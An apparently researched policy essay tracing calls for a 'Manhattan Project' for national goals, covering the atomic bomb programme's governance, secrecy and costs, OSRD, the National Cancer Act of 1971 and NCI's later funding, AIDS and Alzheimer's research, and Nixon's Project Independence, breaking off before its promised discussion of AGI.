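# Past Calls for a "Manhattan Project" for a National Goal: How They Were Governed, What They Delivered, and What This Implies for AGI

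## The original Manhattan Project and how its name became a slogan

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946, and the United States dropped its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since then, American politicians, officers and scientists have called for "a Manhattan Project" for cancer, energy independence, fusion power, climate change, missile defence, countering roadside bombs, and vaccines. The latest proposed goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as or better than people at all or nearly all mental tasks. The wording varies, and some speakers refer to the effort that built the bomb without naming it. People who make these calls usually want a crash programme, in which the government accepts waste and risk to finish by a near date.

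The bomb project did become a crash programme, but it took three years to get there.

### From a letter to an Army command

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that Germany was probably working on the problem. Roosevelt responded by forming the Advisory Committee on Uranium, led by the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee first met that October, and the first federal money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. Through 1940 most of the research took place in university laboratories with funding from private foundations, according to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history.

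Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, sped up the uranium work. In June 1940 he met with Roosevelt for less than ten minutes and won approval for a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the work and stopped American scientists from publishing on it. A year later Roosevelt put him in charge of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with direct access to the president.

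Bush was not yet convinced about the bomb. Two expert reviews, in May and July 1941, had offered him little prospect of important results soon. Several days after the second, he saw a draft report from a British committee codenamed MAUD. It calculated that ten kilograms of purified uranium would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush took this to Roosevelt in October, and the president told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and at what cost, and to come back before producing anything. In January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt returned Bush's next report with an OK and a handwritten suggestion: "I think you had best keep this in your own safe."

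The project needed factories, so that summer Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over sites, materials and construction. Colonel James Marshall set up the Manhattan Engineer District, with its headquarters in New York City, but put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody had the power to settle disputes between the Army and OSRD, and the project could not get a high enough priority for scarce materials. On 17 September 1942 the Army gave the whole job to Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating. Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, dates the crash programme from that appointment.

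Groves answered to a small Military Policy Committee with members from the Army, the Navy and OSRD, but in practice he had full authority over the programme. He kept his Washington office tiny and did most business by telephone or face to face. By his own account, he set deadlines he was sure his people could not meet.

OSRD remained involved until 1 May 1943, when it transferred its fission contracts to the Army. Physicists had established the basic science by then, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. OSRD had placed more than 100 fission contracts worth a total of $19 million, less than 1% of the bomb's final cost.

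### Several routes at once

Most of that final cost went on producing material that could fuel a bomb. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Over 99% is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two. Engineers had to enrich uranium, meaning raise its share of uranium-235, by exploiting a weight difference of less than 2%. They could avoid enrichment by using a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, to turn some uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract and that also works in a bomb.

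In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four candidate processes and could not say which would win. They recommended pushing all four towards production. One was the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outward. Its parts kept failing from vibration, and Groves's committee cancelled it in November. The others went straight to full-scale plants, without the usual pilot stage:

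- The electromagnetic method fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more, and catches the two streams separately.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a long series of barriers with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules pass slightly more easily each time.
- The pile made plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a day *after* Groves had told the chemical firm DuPont to start designing and building the production plant.

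Skipping the pilot plants led to breakdowns and rework. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut the first unit down in December 1943. Workers were building the diffusion plant nearby before anyone could make a usable barrier for it. When Groves changed the barrier's design, workers had to replace newly installed machines in a factory.

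A third enrichment method came late and from outside the project. The Navy had been funding the physicist Philip Abelson's work on thermal diffusion, which separated uranium in tall pipes with one hot wall and one cold wall. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, told Groves about it in April 1944. Groves sent a team to look at it, then built a plant at Oak Ridge that ran on steam from the gaseous diffusion plant's power station.

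By 1945 the project had three enrichment methods plus plutonium, and Norris notes that all of them contributed to the bombs. None of the enrichment plants did what its designers had first hoped. Groves got his uranium by running them in series, with the weaker processes supplying slightly enriched material for the electromagnetic plant to finish. The policy of parallel approaches, often described as a way to make sure of backing the winner, also let Groves succeed by combining plants that had each fallen short.

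The plutonium bomb passed its test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over, and the project ended.

### Money without a hearing

Congress normally spends money in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and caps its spending, but the programme has no money until Congress passes a separate law, called an appropriation. Committees in each chamber draft appropriations after officials have appeared before them to defend their requests.

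Bush wanted to avoid such hearings. In December 1942, when he asked Roosevelt for permission to build the full-scale plants, he warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He proposed that the president instead ask Congress for another $315 million to spend at his own discretion, within a total of $400 million. Wellerstein (2011), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* that Bush was keeping the secret from Congress, even though the enemy was Germany. He also finds a second motive in Bush's other letters, which show that Bush feared any committee would dismiss an atomic bomb as science fiction. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December.

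Legislators noticed that an unexplained project was using up workers and materials. Senator Harry Truman spent years trying to audit it. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House before he relented. In February 1944, according to Stine's Congressional Research Service study *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2008), congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque. Historians differ on how much those leaders knew. Stine repeats the view that they knew nothing about the project, while Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes a small group who learned the secret so that they could get the funding approved and keep their colleagues quiet.

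Open-ended funding mattered because the early cost estimates were far too low. Stine gives an original figure of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Bush's December report raised the estimate to $400 million, though Gosling puts the figure in that report at $500 million. The project eventually cost about $2.2 billion, nearly fifteen times the first estimate and more than five times the $400 million figure. In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, or nearly one American in every thousand, and most of the workers did not know what they were making.

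Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a lower total, $1.89 billion, because its breakdown runs only to December 1945.

| Site | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
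| Everything else | Raw materials, other research, heavy water, overhead | $237 million | 13% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together account for a little over 80% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Los Alamos, which dominates most accounts of the bomb, cost about a seventh as much as the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that almost three-quarters of the money went on plant rather than running costs, and concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

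### Seven features

Seven features of this history are worth separating, because a later programme can have some of them and lack others.

1. A defined product. Everyone knew what a finished bomb was, so Groves could judge each decision by whether it brought one closer.
2. A government buyer. The government that paid for the bomb was also its only customer, so nobody had to make it cheap or attractive enough to sell.
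3. Basic science largely settled. Money buys speed most reliably when the remaining problems are ones of engineering.
4. One head with first claim on resources. Groves could end in days an argument that had stalled the project all summer, and when copper ran short he borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for his magnets.
5. Money to match. The budget grew with the difficulty of the work, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of five did not stop construction.
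6. Parallel approaches. Paying for several technical routes at once protected the project from its leaders' inability to tell which would work.
7. Secrecy. It spared Groves the hearings, audits and regional bargaining that a public programme of that size would have faced.

The third feature is the easiest to overstate. Physicists had good reason to think that every route would work, but nobody had run any of them at scale. DuPont's managers told Groves in 1942 that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible at best and unlikely. Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, calls the project a huge gamble at long odds that looks safe only because it succeeded. Norris's description of the theories as "well-founded but largely untested" seems about right. Extra money may do much less for a programme that still lacks the theory.

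A single success also can't show which of the seven were necessary. In 1958, during the country's crash programme for ballistic missiles, Groves advised the government to put one man in charge, keep him outside the White House, give him absolute authority and define the objective simply. Groves had held that role himself, so he might be expected to recommend it. Norris instead credits the Corps of Engineers and its officers, who were used to very large jobs. Before the bomb, Groves had overseen more than $8 billion of Army construction, four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Norris also warns against copying the project's habit of doing research, development and production at the same time. The Pentagon did this with planes, missiles and tanks during the Cold War, and congressional committees blamed the practice for billions of dollars of waste on equipment that often did not work.

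Secrecy is the most disputed item. Gosling calls it a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Wellerstein points out that costs rose fivefold without a debate and that the project's purpose changed. Scientists had begun the work for fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany turned out to have no serious programme, and the target became Japan. By then, he argues, so much money had been spent that nobody near the top could raise the question of stopping. Planning for the post-war years fell to a few people in a hurry, and the expensive new plants went into decline until the late 1940s. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply. Secrecy hid the project from Congress better than from Stalin, a poor result for security, though it may have helped keep construction on schedule.

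### The slogan and its critics

For decades after 1945, few people invoked the Manhattan Project by name as a model for other work. Wellerstein searched Google's scanned American English books for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". Both phrases were rare throughout the Cold War and became more common only with the fall of the Soviet Union. This is a rough measure because it excludes speeches and misses references that don't name the project, such as those to the effort that split the atom. It is therefore a better guide to when the phrase became popular than to when the idea did. By the early 2010s, Wellerstein's automatic news alert for "Manhattan Project" was turning up calls for a new one almost every week, for AIDS, solar power, thorium reactors, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from the rising sea.

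Wellerstein writes that people who call for a Manhattan Project seem to mean that the government should gather all the experts, give them nearly unlimited resources, let them follow every lead, and expect results in three to five years. His best-known objection is that the request contradicts itself and makes "about as much sense as ordering up your own surprise party". Nobody publicly called for the original project. A few well-connected insiders lobbied for it in private, and Groves's security staff would have visited anyone who demanded an American atomic bomb in a newspaper in 1943.

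This argument is hard to answer as a point about the phrase but weaker as a point about policy, because a speaker can reasonably want the other six features without the seventh. The Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon in 1969, had a single goal, a government customer and a great deal of money, and Congress paid for it in the open. Wellerstein himself suggests Apollo as the more realistic model, and one that is compatible with democratic institutions. But Apollo does not refute his further argument that freedom from audit was a condition of spending so much on something so improbable while other parts of the war effort faced shortages. If he is right, a public project has to persuade appropriations committees every year to grant the kind of money that Groves got by not explaining himself. It needs some other reason for Congress to keep paying, as Apollo had in the rivalry with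 the Soviet Union.

Gross and Sampat make a different complaint, that people who use the slogan cite the wrong wartime programme. The bomb was one item in the portfolio of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The agency had about 850 full-time employees at its peak and ran almost no laboratories of its own. It spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts with universities and firms, covering radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria drugs, the proximity fuze (a radio device that sets off a shell near its target) and dozens of other problems. Civilian scientists chose the projects together with the officers who would use the results. They could review a proposal within a week and authorise work by letter long before anyone signed a contract. The contracts set an objective and left the method to the researcher.

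OSRD also organised its work differently for each problem, a part of the history that the slogan omits. Radar was a system of many connected parts, so OSRD concentrated the work in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that grew to nearly 4,000 people. The search for a malaria drug was easy to divide, and OSRD spread it across scores of firms and universities that tested more than 14,000 compounds, although the drug soldiers took, atabrine, had been on the market before the war. For penicillin, OSRD backed two routes, growing the mould in bulk and making the molecule synthetically. Growing the mould proved the better route, and the synthetic programme closed.

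Gross and Sampat think OSRD is a better guide than the Manhattan Project for crises that create many problems at once and involve many kinds of user. Their main example is Covid-19. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, was inspired by the Manhattan Project and delivered vaccines. But they note that there was no equivalent for diagnostic tests, treatments or safety in schools, and no central body to decide which questions needed answers. They also consider OSRD the closer match for climate change, because climate research has many goals and many customers.

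They concede that OSRD had an effectively unlimited budget, a country united by war, and almost no rivals, since the federal government had funded little outside research before 1940. They also note that a new agency today would enter a crowded field and a divided political system, and that climate change would require cooperation between governments on a scale the wartime allies never attempted. They acknowledge that part of the evidence for OSRD's merits comes from the men who ran it, who had their own views to promote about postwar science policy. When Roosevelt asked Bush what peacetime could learn from the experiment, Bush mostly urged caution about applying wartime methods.

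Their largest concession is that low-carbon technology has a different kind of buyer. Nearly all of OSRD's many users belonged to the American armed services or to allied governments, and they wanted the equipment badly enough to take it half-finished. Low-carbon technology has to be sold to private firms and households around the world, who already own equipment that works.

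## Enlarging a research agency: the War on Cancer

In December 1946, sixteen months after Hiroshima, US Surgeon General Thomas Parran described a widespread public demand for an attack on cancer "with the same vigor and ingenuity that were used to win the war", and he expected it to grow. The demand reached the White House a quarter of a century later and led to the National Cancer Act of 1971 and a federal cancer budget that more than tripled in six years. The campaigners had also wanted a new authority to spend the money, but the money went to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which Congress had founded in 1937.

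In 1970 NCI was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, which was part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Congress had given the institute just over $2 billion since its founding, about what the atomic bomb had cost.

### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker was a New York philanthropist whose husband, the advertising executive Albert Lasker, died of cancer in 1952. In the 1940s the couple and their friends took control of the American Cancer Society from its physicians and made it fund research. She then spent two decades lobbying Congress for medical research money. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the 1971 campaign partly to her distress when that funding began growing more slowly in the late 1960s.

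Lasker found a plan in a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a physician in Denver. Garb thought the space programme had shown that money attracts talented scientists, and that an agency answering to the president does better than one inside a department. In December 1969 a committee with the same address as Lasker's foundation ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukaemia, who believed a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the planning that had put a man on the Moon.

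Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health, agreed to appoint a panel of outside consultants. It had 13 laypeople, 13 scientists and a budget of $250,000, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. Lasker helped choose the members. To win over the Republican White House, she and Laurance Rockefeller recruited Republican businessmen, including Elmer Bobst, a drug company executive and close friend of President Richard Nixon. Benno Schmidt, who ran an investment firm, became chairman. Meanwhile, Congress resolved, without a dissenting vote in either chamber, that the conquest of cancer by 1976 should be a national crusade.

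The panel's staff director, Robert Sweek, had managed a reactor programme at the Atomic Energy Commission. He wanted a central plan, with contracts that specified what researchers should achieve. Scientists on the panel wanted to keep the grant system, in which researchers propose their own work and other scientists judge it. One member recalled that the staff was "hot for a Manhattan Project" and that the panel "fudged the issue".

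In December 1970 the panel recommended a National Cancer Authority outside NIH, a national plan, and a budget that would rise from about $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. When Schmidt first asked the members that September, only five supported an authority outside NIH, but he persuaded the scientists over the next few weeks. Nobody consulted the heads of NIH or HEW.

The panel finished its scientific chapters last, after agreeing on its recommendations. The chapters list 103 promising areas of research, from immunology to chemical causes of cancer. A list that long is closer to a survey of a field than to the bomb project's four parallel approaches of 1942.

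### The fight over control

Nixon took up the cause in his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, asking for an extra $100 million and for cancer research to get the sort of "concentrated effort that split the atom" and landed astronauts on the Moon. He repeated the line that May in his *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* (1971). NCI's history attributes the phrase "War on Cancer" to Nixon, but the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer*, a guide to his papers, says his administration never used it.

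At first, Nixon wanted the money without a new law. Three days after his speech, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced S. 34, a bill to create the independent authority.

Most scientists welcomed the money but opposed creating a separate cancer authority. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, argued that it would cut cancer research off from virologists, immunologists and cell biologists throughout his agency whose work on other diseases was vital to it. Philip Lee, a former assistant secretary at HEW, expected heart disease campaigners to want their own authority the next year, followed by campaigners on arthritis or alcoholism. John Cooper, who spoke for the medical schools, told senators that cancer research lacked the scientific understanding that had underpinned the Manhattan Project and the space programme. When a senator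 asked whether ten years of funding on the scale of the Moon programme would have conquered cancer, Marston answered "absolutely no", because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas".

The scientists' case against a separate cancer agency is hard to dismiss as self-interest, though Kennedy suspected that the medical schools were protecting their income. The schools had received about $770 million from the federal government in fiscal 1969, including $540 million for research, and Cooper admitted worrying that a new authority would favour contracts over the research his members did best. But cancer specialists stood to gain from an agency of their own, and even their professional body, the American Association for Cancer Research, would not endorse one, although its president sat on Schmidt's panel.

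By late March the proposal for an independent agency looked unlikely to get through Kennedy's own subcommittee. Then, on 20 April, the advice columnist Ann Landers told her readers to write to their senators with the message "Vote for S. 34". At least 250,000 letters had arrived by mid-May, and later estimates were closer to a million. Republican senators who had opposed the bill feared appearing "in favor of cancer" and asked the White House for a way out.

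Nixon's staff gave him four options. He picked a cancer agency inside NIH whose head would report to the secretary of HEW, but changed the plan so that "the director will report to me." He announced it on 11 May in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), where he promised the agency its own budget but cautioned that biomedical research was "a notoriously unpredictable enterprise".

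Nixon's bill, S. 1828, which HEW sent to Congress that afternoon, left out the separate budget. Schmidt, Kennedy, Javits and the White House then rewrote it, keeping its number but adopting most of the substance of Kennedy's bill. Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, objected that the new agency would be part of NIH "in name only". The Senate passed the bill 79 to 1 on 7 July, with only Nelson voting against it.

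Opponents did better in the House. Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat who chaired its health subcommittee, reasoned that "you can't fight something with nothing" and wrote a rival bill. It kept NCI's director under the director of NIH but let the institute's budget request go straight to the president. Rogers held four weeks of hearings, and the House passed his bill on 15 November by 350 to 5.

When House and Senate negotiators met in December, the senators hardly defended the independent agency. Several preferred Rogers's bill, and the White House had already told House Republicans that the bill was acceptable. Nixon signed the compromise on 23 December 1971.

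### What the institute gained

Under the US Congress's *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, NCI stayed inside NIH but acquired several things that no other institute there had:

- A bypass budget. NCI's director sends the institute's annual request directly to the president. The heads of NIH and the department may comment on it but can't change it.
- A director whom the president appoints. On everything except the budget, the director still reports to the director of NIH.
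- The President's Cancer Panel, whose three members have to meet at least twelve times a year and tell the president immediately about any delay in the programme.
- Permission to set up 15 new cancer centres for clinical research, training and demonstrating new treatments, with up to $5 million a year each on top of construction costs.

The Act gave the president less control than Nixon claimed in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, which declared that the president could now "take personal command" of the effort. He could choose the director and would see the institute's own budget request, but day-to-day authority still ran through NIH. The Act's goal was also weaker than the one the consultants had proposed. They had wanted the new authority's legal mission to be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time", but the Act's stated purpose is "to advance the national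 effort against cancer", without specifying a date or a finished product.

The money did come, though always below the ceilings that Congress had authorised.

| Fiscal year | Authorised ceiling | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | $233 million |
| 1972 | $420 million | $379 million |
| 1973 | $530 million | $492 million |
| 1974 | $640 million | $527 million |
| 1975 | $804 million | $692 million |
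| 1976 | $899 million | $762 million |
| 1977 | $1,074 million | $815 million |

These figures are Rettig's; at the signing, Nixon cited $337.5 million for fiscal 1972. The budget grew 3.5 times in six years, or about 2.3 times after inflation, and in 1976 it came close to the bottom of the range the consultants had asked for. Few calls for a Manhattan Project have raised so much money so quickly.

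For a while, Schmidt was something like a single head of the programme. He had resisted the final design of the President's Cancer Panel, but he became its first chairman, helped to replace NCI's director within five months, and questioned the staff closely about nearly everything they did. Rettig considered him the real chairman of the board. His influence was more personal than institutional. *The US President's Cancer Panel* (Paradis, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes today's panel as strictly advisory. The members who served from 2012 to 2018 produced four reports and had to persuade other bodies to act on them.

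NCI also wrote the national plan. About 250 scientists in 40 groups helped fill seven volumes with objectives and project areas. The plan helped explain the programme to Congress, but NCI's managers made little use of it in running the programme.

### The virus programme

NCI already had one large effort of the kind Sweek wanted. Its Special Virus Cancer Program, which began in the 1960s, was looking for viruses that cause cancer in people. More than 100 viruses were known to cause cancer in animals. If viruses caused human cancers too, a vaccine might prevent them, as the polio vaccine had prevented polio.

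Under the programme, NCI's staff chose which lines of research to follow and contracted laboratories to do the work. Contracting works well when the buyer can describe what is needed, as Groves could when he hired DuPont to build a plutonium plant. NCI's staff were much less able to do this. Schmidt's consultants had acknowledged in 1970 that the search in humans had so far produced hypotheses but no confirmed cause.

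After complaints from outside scientists, NCI's advisory board set up a review in March 1973 under Norman Zinder of Rockefeller University. In its report a year later, Zinder's committee agreed that the search for cancer viruses made scientific sense but objected to the aim of developing vaccines, because researchers understood too little about cancer for the polio vaccine to be a useful model.

The committee was harsher about the contracts. Officials who ran the programme dominated the review of proposals, and some reviewers held contracts themselves or hoped to get them. Some contracts extended the officials' own laboratory research. Most virologists outside the programme had no way to take part. The committee was "quite sure" that the same money would have achieved much more if more laboratories had competed for it.

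Nobody could test that last claim, and university scientists stood to gain from open competition, but the conflicts of interest were real. NCI brought in outside advisers and tightened its review of contracts across the institute. Grants rose from half of its combined spending on grants and contracts in 1972 to 55% by 1974.

Officials in 1971 could not have written contracts for two later discoveries about the causes of cancer. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene, which helped to turn cancer research towards mutations in patients' own genes. In the early 1980s Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany linked human papillomaviruses to cervical cancer, and a vaccine against these viruses reached American patients in 2006. The programme's planners were right that a vaccine could prevent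 a human cancer, but they had concentrated mostly on other viruses.

### Deaths, and what brought them down

In 1986 *Progress against Cancer?*, by the statistician John Bailar and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It judged the effort by death rates, adjusted for the ageing of the population, because survival figures can mislead. Finding a tumour three years earlier adds three years to survival after diagnosis, even if the patient dies no later. The adjusted death rate rose almost 9%, from 170 per 100,000 people in 1962 to 185 in 1982. Bailar and Smith called 35 years of work centred on treatment a "qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

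*How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (Kaluzny and O'Brien, 2020) describes the institute's plan to cut cancer deaths by as much as half between 1985 and 2000, with tobacco among its main targets. Kaluzny and O'Brien judge that the institute did too little to have a major effect on smoking rates.

The cancer death rate peaked in 1991, twenty years after the Act, and has fallen ever since. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* reports that the rate was 34% below its peak by 2023 and estimates that the decline had prevented about 4.8 million deaths.

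Goddard and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, used statistical models to divide up the credit for five common cancers: breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate. They estimated that 5.94 million deaths had been avoided. Their results work out roughly as follows:

| Cause | Deaths avoided | Share |
|---|---|---|
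| Less smoking | 3.4 million | 57% |
| Screening, including removal of precancerous growths | 1.4 million | 23% |
| Better treatment | 1.2 million | 20% |

Smoking is the easiest of these to separate from the War on Cancer. The Surgeon General officially named cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer in 1964, seven years before the Act, and taxes, advertising limits and bans on smoking indoors contributed a great deal to the later decline in smoking.

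The screening estimate is less secure. Kaluzny and O'Brien report that in a large NCI trial that began in 1991, screening for colorectal cancer cut deaths from it by 26%, but screening for prostate, lung and ovarian cancer had no significant effect on deaths. Goddard and colleagues still credit screening with more than half of the prostate cancer deaths avoided. Many men in the trial's comparison group had prostate tests anyway, which may explain part of the disagreement.

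Treatment probably accounts for more than a fifth of the deaths avoided across all cancers, because the five cancers in the study don't include leukaemia or lymphoma, against which drugs have been especially effective. For breast cancer, treatment accounts for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided. NCI paid for much of the research behind these gains, but they came over decades, and no single cure was responsible.

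### The Moonshots and NCI since 2025

President Barack Obama launched another campaign, the Cancer Moonshot, in January 2016. He put Vice President Joe Biden in charge, whose son had died of brain cancer the year before. The campaign aimed to make a decade's worth of progress in five years. That December Congress authorised $1.8 billion for it over seven years, and later appropriated the full amount. This added about $260 million a year to NCI's existing budget of more than $5 billion. The money paid for additional research networks, tissue atlases and trials within NCI's existing system.

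Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in February 2022, aiming to cut the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. This target was better defined than "conquest" because anyone can check it against published statistics. The Moonshot's dedicated funding ran out in 2023, however, and Congress did not renew it. Biden also won funding for ARPA-H, a new agency for high-risk health research. The old dispute about independence resumed and ended in a similar compromise, with ARPA-H formally part of NIH but its director reporting to the health secretary.

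NCI's special status has given it limited protection. In its bypass budget for fiscal 2025, the institute asked for about $11.5 billion, and Congress provided $7.2 billion. The Trump administration then proposed cutting NCI to about $4.5 billion for fiscal 2026. Congress refused and in early 2026 appropriated about $7.35 billion, slightly more than the year before.

The administration could still change how NCI spent its money. In 2025 it made NIH's institutes pay for more of their multi-year grants up front, which left less for new ones. NCI told applicants it would fund only about the top 4% of proposals, down from about 10% in 2024. NCI also had no permanent director from January 2025 until Anthony Letai took over that autumn. The men who designed the bypass budget wanted to free NCI from the bureaucracy between it and the president, and they did not plan for a president who wanted to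 shrink it.

### AIDS and Alzheimer's

The writer and activist Larry Kramer called for a Manhattan Project for AIDS in the *New York Times* in 1990. Congress responded in 1993 by strengthening the Office of AIDS Research, a small coordinating office inside NIH. The office gained a bypass budget of its own and the power to plan AIDS research across all the institutes. Several institute directors objected to another layer between them and their money, and Congress soon resumed appropriating AIDS funds to each institute.

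AIDS researchers had an advantage over the cancer researchers of 1971 because they had identified the virus by 1984 and knew which of its enzymes to attack. Drug companies brought out protease inhibitors in 1995 and 1996, and doctors found that combinations of drugs could suppress the virus. The US death rate from HIV fell by almost half in 1997. The protease inhibitors were well into development in 1993, so the reorganisation can't have contributed much to them.

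For Alzheimer's disease, the national plan came before the increase in funding. The National Alzheimer's Project Act, which Obama signed in January 2011, required a plan and an advisory council but provided no research funds. The first plan, in 2012, set a goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. Congress gave Alzheimer's research its own bypass budget in 2014, and NIH's annual spending on dementia rose from about $450 million in 2011 to more than $3.8 billion in 2024.

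That is a larger proportional increase than cancer research received in the 1970s, but the deadline passed without a cure or a proven way to prevent the disease. The most notable new treatments, lecanemab and donanemab, remove a protein called amyloid from the brain. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo. As with cancer, Congress had enlarged an existing research system and let it submit budget requests directly. The deadline was also based more on hope than on any known route to a treatment. In 2024, a year before the deadline, Congress extended the project to 2035.

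## Setting a national target: Project Independence and synthetic fuels

Less than two years after signing the National Cancer Act, Nixon again invoked the effort to build the atomic bomb, this time for energy. In October 1973 Arab oil producers had cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States because it supported Israel in that month's war. In his televised *Address* of 7 November 1973, Nixon warned Americans that oil supplies that winter would fall at least 10%, and perhaps 17%, short of demand. He asked households to turn their thermostats down by six degrees, governors to cut speed limits to 50 miles an hour, and the Atomic Energy Commission to help bring nuclear plants into service in six years instead of ten.

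Turning to the long term, he said the Manhattan Project and Apollo had shown what Americans could do when they had a clear goal. He wanted "unified direction" for a new effort called Project Independence, and he pledged that by 1980 the country would be able to "meet America's energy needs from America's own energy resources".

The goal was less definite than building a bomb or landing on the Moon, even though it had a date. Oil imports are the difference between what a country uses and what it produces. Millions of drivers, householders, factory managers and oil companies determine those two quantities, and in the 1970s foreign governments strongly influenced the price. Nixon was also somewhat unclear about what he had promised. In the sentence before he set the goal, he spoke only of developing "the potential" for self-sufficiency, and a country with that potential would still import oil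 whenever foreign oil was cheaper.

Nixon said he had ordered funding "far in excess" of what the bomb had cost, and energy research did receive funding on that scale. Stine puts federal spending on it at an average of $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, in 2007 dollars, compared with $7 billion for Apollo and $4 billion for the Manhattan Project. But energy research took a smaller share of a larger economy, at most 0.1% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for each of the earlier programmes.

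### Four agencies in four years

In December 1973 Nixon created a Federal Energy Office in the White House and put William Simon, the deputy treasury secretary, in charge. Simon's staff spent the winter dividing scarce fuel among regions and refineries. The following spring Congress turned the office into the Federal Energy Administration, which controlled oil prices and allocation and analysed policy.

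Research went to a separate Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which Nixon had requested in his speech. Congress created it in October 1974, two months after he resigned. ERDA inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, including the remaining Manhattan Project sites. It could fund research on coal, solar power or fusion, but it had no control over how much companies drilled or how much fuel drivers used.

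Congress tackled consumption in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which the Senate approved by 58 to 40 in December 1975, according to Voteview (1975). The Act required carmakers to raise the average fuel economy of new cars to 27.5 miles a gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 figure. It also authorised a Strategic Petroleum Reserve of up to a billion barrels. Many of its provisions came from President Gerald Ford's own proposals, as the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Core Collections on Energy Policy* (2008) notes. Ford had also wanted to lift federal price controls on domestic oil, but the Act extended them. By keeping petrol cheaper, the controls encouraged driving and discouraged drilling, which worked against the rest of the law.

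The oil reserve had more in common with the bomb project than anything else in the energy programme did. The government had a clear goal, to store crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf coast. It was the only customer, and the work needed no new science. Filling the caverns took far longer than planned, but by 2010 they held more than 700 million barrels. The reserve made a sudden loss of supply less dangerous, but it did not make the country self-sufficient, and much of the stored oil was imported.

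President Jimmy Carter called the energy problem "the moral equivalent of war". At his request Congress merged ERDA, the Federal Energy Administration and dozens of other offices and programmes into a Department of Energy, which opened on 1 October 1977. Energy policy now had a single secretary, but responsibility for it within Congress was as divided as before. Time's *How the House beat a bid to create a single energy committee* counted 83 House committees and subcommittees that claimed some part of it.

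### Modelling self-sufficiency

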